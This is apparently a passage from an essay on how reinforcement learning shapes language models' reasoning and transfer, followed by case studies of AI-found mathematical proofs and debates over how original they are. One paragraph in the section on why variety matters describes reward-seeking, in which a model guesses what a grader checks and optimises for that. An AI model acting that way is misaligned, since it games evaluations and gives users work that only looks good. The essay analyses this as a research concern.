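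*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in eight models, over 99% of the improvement in reasoning came from the largest *rank-1* part of the change in each table of weights, meaning a part in which every row is a multiple of one row. Such a simple change looks more like strengthening an existing skill than building a new one. But it isn't proof, since a simple change might also be enough to connect two skills that the model had never used together.

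The best evidence on the other side concerns such connections. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters. For instance, one function might reverse a string and another might double its last letter, so applying both in turn changes "cat" to "tacc". They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle new pairs of functions and longer chains than it had practised. Next-token training on the same problems didn't have this effect. The ability to combine steps also carried over to a different task, if the model already knew that task's individual steps.

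These results are easier to reconcile than the two sides suggest. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10 billion attempts, so no practical number of attempts would reveal the ability. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the ten-step problem about 60% of the time. The original model could sometimes do each step, but it had no useful ability to solve the whole problem. Yue and colleagues used problems that the original models could solve within a few hundred attempts, where reinforcement learning can't appear to do much more than increase reliability.

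An ability that appears once in 128 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Yue and colleagues argue persuasively that the reinforcement learning they examined drew on abilities the models had gained in pretraining, which agrees with Pachocki's opinion. But they studied published models from 2025 with at most 32 billion weights, and they suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might take models beyond those abilities.

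### Why variety matters

Competition between strategies during reinforcement learning may explain why models lose some solutions, and it is also relevant to transfer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses this competition with equations similar to those biologists use for competing populations. The strategies share one set of weights, so an update that favours one affects the others. The analysis implies that a correct strategy can become less common if it is less general than its rivals. For example, a model might stop using a trick for one type of geometry problem because placing every figure on a coordinate grid earns rewards more often. It would then fail the few problems that only the trick could solve.

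If general strategies have this advantage, more varied training should increase it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training steps. In a single environment, all 10,000 reinforce both a trick that works only there and a strategy that works everywhere. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, about 100 reinforce each local trick, while all 10,000 still reinforce the general strategy. Training could then favor the general strategy even if the model rarely used it at first.

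*Physics of RL* makes this idea more exact with a mathematical toy model, in which a general strategy that starts out rarer can still come to dominate if the training is sufficiently more varied. Real training is messier than the model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to check whether variety has this effect in real training.

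An advantage for general strategies could explain how very broad training produces general procedures, and the coverage and procedure views would then be less opposed than they seem. On the coverage view, variety helps because it leaves fewer new tasks. In the toy model, variety also changes which strategy wins, so it should help with tasks outside the training mixture too. Researchers could test this by training on more environments while keeping the total amount of training fixed, then testing on environments unlike any used in training.

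However, the winning strategy may not be the one developers want. The general strategy in the toy model is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and does that. Guessing what the grader checks is useful in many environments, just as careful arithmetic is. A model that learned to guess this way could do well on a wide range of benchmarks but disappoint its users on tasks that nobody grades.

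### Unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that practice at other tasks would be of little direct help. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the first collection in 2024, and that December an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76%. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on ARC's public practice puzzles, so the result isn't purely transfer, but the model still had to work out the rules of the test puzzles.

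A second collection followed in March 2025, with the same kind of coloured grids but rules that interact in more complicated ways. The o3 models solved less than 5% of it. That drop resembles the one He and colleagues found between single operations and sequences, since a solver who can find one rule still has to apply several together. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50%. Such fast progress is evidence against the idea that models can't handle new rules. It's unclear how much of it came from better reasoning in general, because a developer can generate any number of similar puzzles for training, and outsiders can't retrain the model without them.

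The training experiments, which don't have this problem, mostly used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. In those models, skill carried over when the new task needed the same steps and the model could recognise that it did. Skill often failed to carry over when the problem was represented differently, when the model had to combine steps it had practised only separately, or when the task needed one operation the model hadn't learned. A modest amount of practice usually overcame the first two obstacles, and the earlier training could make that practice more effective. This is more transfer than a store of separate answers would allow, but far less than we would expect if training improved a single reasoning ability used in every task. Much of the breadth of current models therefore probably still depends on how many kinds of task their developers have trained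 them on.

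## What AI-found mathematical proofs show

In 2026 language models settled hundreds of open questions in mathematics. Their training can't have included the answers, because nobody had found them yet, so these results test novelty in a way that benchmarks can't.

Some questions listed as open are unsuitable as test cases because they have forgotten answers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes an example from Christmas 2025. Two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Famous problems are safer test cases because specialists would have noticed a published answer.

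### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. A shrunken grid does better. On an ordinary grid, a distance of 5 occurs in 12 directions, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. If we shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, there are about 6n pairs. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in many more ways, and his count grew as

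n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. It found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ stays the same however large n gets. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

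Each point on Erdős's grid stands for a complex number a + bi, with two whole-number parts. The model used number systems with more and more parts as the number of points increased, then projected the points back onto the plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), where nine mathematicians present and discuss a simplified proof, Sawin explains why people had missed this approach. The natural way to generalise the grid is to take more and more points from a single richer number system. Every such system gives the same growth rate that Erdős found, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help.

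OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and that no surrounding software guided its search for a proof. People chose the set of Erdős problems to try, checked the proof and used another OpenAI model to improve the write-up.

The nine mathematicians differ on how original the construction was. Its number systems came from work that specialists already knew, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but "highly non-trivial" generalisation of Erdős's own. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found it if someone had assembled them to look for a counterexample. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to build a counterexample, warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

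### Three inputs with the same output

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that use addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Suppose that such a rule never gives two neighbouring inputs the same output. The conjecture implied that no two inputs, however far apart, could then have the same output. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

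(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A short calculation shows that the rule's *Jacobian determinant* is −2 everywhere, which guarantees that neighbouring inputs have different outputs.

The example is easy to check but would have been very hard to find by trying formulas at random. Terence Tao calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant. A general rule of this kind has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three polynomials.

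Tao then explains the example in terms of school algebra. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. These three factorizations are the inputs, and the cubic is their shared output. If the linear and quadratic parts have no root in common, a small change can't turn one factorization into another, so neighbouring inputs give different outputs. Surprisingly, with one extra condition, these pairs of polynomials correspond exactly to ordinary triples of numbers. Tao writes that he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

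It is harder to say what the model did alone in this case. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the formula. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how someone could have found one with elementary mathematics and no AI.

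### A faster algorithm and a strange code

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is a *minimum spanning tree*. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which presents an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades, though earlier algorithms had come close. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes one that was slower only by a factor that grows extremely slowly, and another that was just as fast but relied on random choices. Khanna and colleagues write that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention",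 and that they themselves verified, simplified and clarified the result.

The last case is the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = b (mod p)

Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99% of a large set of these equations. The conjecture says that even finding values that satisfy 1% of them is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. An OpenAI model proved it, and the company released the proof in October along with 371 other results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson reports the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". (A code here is a way of writing a message with built-in redundancy.)

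Three weeks later, after studying the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she called the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test" in a lecture abstract, which Aaronson posted in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026). She still regarded the new code as original, but it had come to look like a variation on the Hadamard code, a textbook construction. Similarly, the Jacobian example looked like a miracle until Tao and others related it to multiplying polynomials. How alien a proof seems therefore depends partly on how long people have studied it, and first impressions are a poor measure of originality.

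### Recombination and invention

These results show that the models did not retrieve stored answers. Nearly every human proof recombines known techniques, so the objection that the models did the same can't be tested until someone defines what counts as recombination.

In the *Remarks*, Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge offers a way to make it precise. He asks how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. If the shortest sufficient series of hints takes k bits to write down, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

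2ᵏ + t

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible series. At one minute per series, 10 bits would take about 17 hours and 40 bits about two million years. Common advice such as "look for a counterexample" gets a shorter code than a surprising idea. Proofs then range by degree from *recombinations*, which experts could reach from published results with a short series of hints, to *inventions*, which would require a long one.

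Gowers guesses that, by this measure, the unit distance proof was fairly close to recombination. His hints were to look for a counterexample, to generalise the known construction and, on Sawin's advice, to try number systems with more and more parts while keeping the primes involved small, though an expert might need a few more hints. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gives his guess some support. It describes software that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access and passed partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, it had reached the central design of OpenAI's solution. If Gemini's training text contained nothing about that solution, at least two different systems could find this approach.

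The human mathematicians Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved a related Erdős conjecture, and Gowers thought that their proof would need much longer hints. He was relieved that the result from OpenAI's model was a counterexample, since a computer might find one by trying many things and getting lucky. He also expected models to soon solve problems that would be harder to explain away.

That seems to have happened. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no small combination of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent. To prove this, a model has to rule out every small combination, so it can't succeed by stumbling on one that works. Aaronson writes that both proofs appear to combine a "highly nontrivial" compression step with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". The proofs may still be recombination, but the compression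 step could need a long hint.

Nobody has measured k for any of these proofs, and nobody could yet try for the most famous one, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude produced that proof in November, in 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London is quoted as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

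A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 2010, when Guth and Katz found their proof, and ask it to prove the same theorem. Mathematicians already understand that proof and could estimate how long the hints would have to be.

### How each view explains the proofs

On the language view, mathematics is a written language with unusually strict regularities, and a new theorem can be a continuation of old ones. Many texts on number theory prove something for numbers of the form a + bi and then extend it to richer systems, so a model that has learned this pattern might well try the same step on Erdős's grid. The effect of prompts also fits this view. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it the answer was unknown, so they made problems sound easier than they were. Calling a problem unsolved might hinder the model because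 few texts that do so go on to solve it. When Claude found a new result on the Riemann zeta function, the human input was mostly messages such as "keep going", which Anthropic thinks helped.

But a model that merely continued the literature on unit distances should have tried to prove Erdős right, as most mathematicians did. Shankar reports that the model instead spent most of its chain of thought looking for a counterexample. The language view also doesn't explain how a model picks the rare continuation that leads to a proof among the many that don't.

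The procedure view explains this selection as general reasoning. Tsimerman lists some of the choices in the unit distance construction, such as how large the primes and the region should be, and each choice affects the others. A template is unlikely to settle all of them. Shankar writes that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically. This suggests general reasoning, but a correct proof doesn't establish what process produced it.

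Kambhampati's explanation belongs to the coverage view. He told Quanta Magazine that models improve at mathematics and programming because these are *verifiable domains*, where a proof is either correct or not and a program either runs or doesn't. Developers can therefore reward correct attempts automatically and on a huge scale. A model then needs only enough examples of what the steps look like to put together a plausible result, which someone can verify. A model trained this way also learns from its own successful attempts, so a technique that appears nowhere in human writing may not be new to the model.

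Automatic checks also help after training. Aaronson writes that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and that it solved about 10% of them, using roughly three hours of computing for each one it solved. If the model had offered a solution to every problem, a perfect checker would have picked out the roughly 400 right answers from about 3,600 wrong ones. Wood similarly says that we can't tell from the unit distance result how often models have claimed false proofs.

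So Kambhampati is right that checking makes models more successful, but this doesn't show that they lack general procedures, since people also learn mathematics by having their mistakes corrected. His argument is stronger as a warning about subjects where answers are harder to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, draws a similar boundary. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". This alarms him because it includes making better AI.

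### Work that a computer can't check

Explaining a proof is a mathematical task without an automatic check. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that she couldn't read it without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant. The paper proved a major conjecture correctly but explained the proof poorly, as one would expect if training had rewarded only correctness. Models can help with explanations, though. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is* (2026) credits an early geometric account of the Jacobian example to Andy Jiang, who also found it using AI.

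Asking good questions is another such task. Buzzard said in July that machines are "abysmal" at it, and that their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). He also said that AI couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Results in the following months made that claim out of date, so his opinion of the questions may be out of date too. Gowers expects models to become good at asking questions and building theories soon.

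The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and it became only slightly better at medical questions, which were multiple-choice and easy to mark. For open-ended work, researchers could ask specialists to judge questions or explanations without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Testing a model trained only on problems with automatic checks would be most informative, because good results could not come from direct practice at open-ended tasks.
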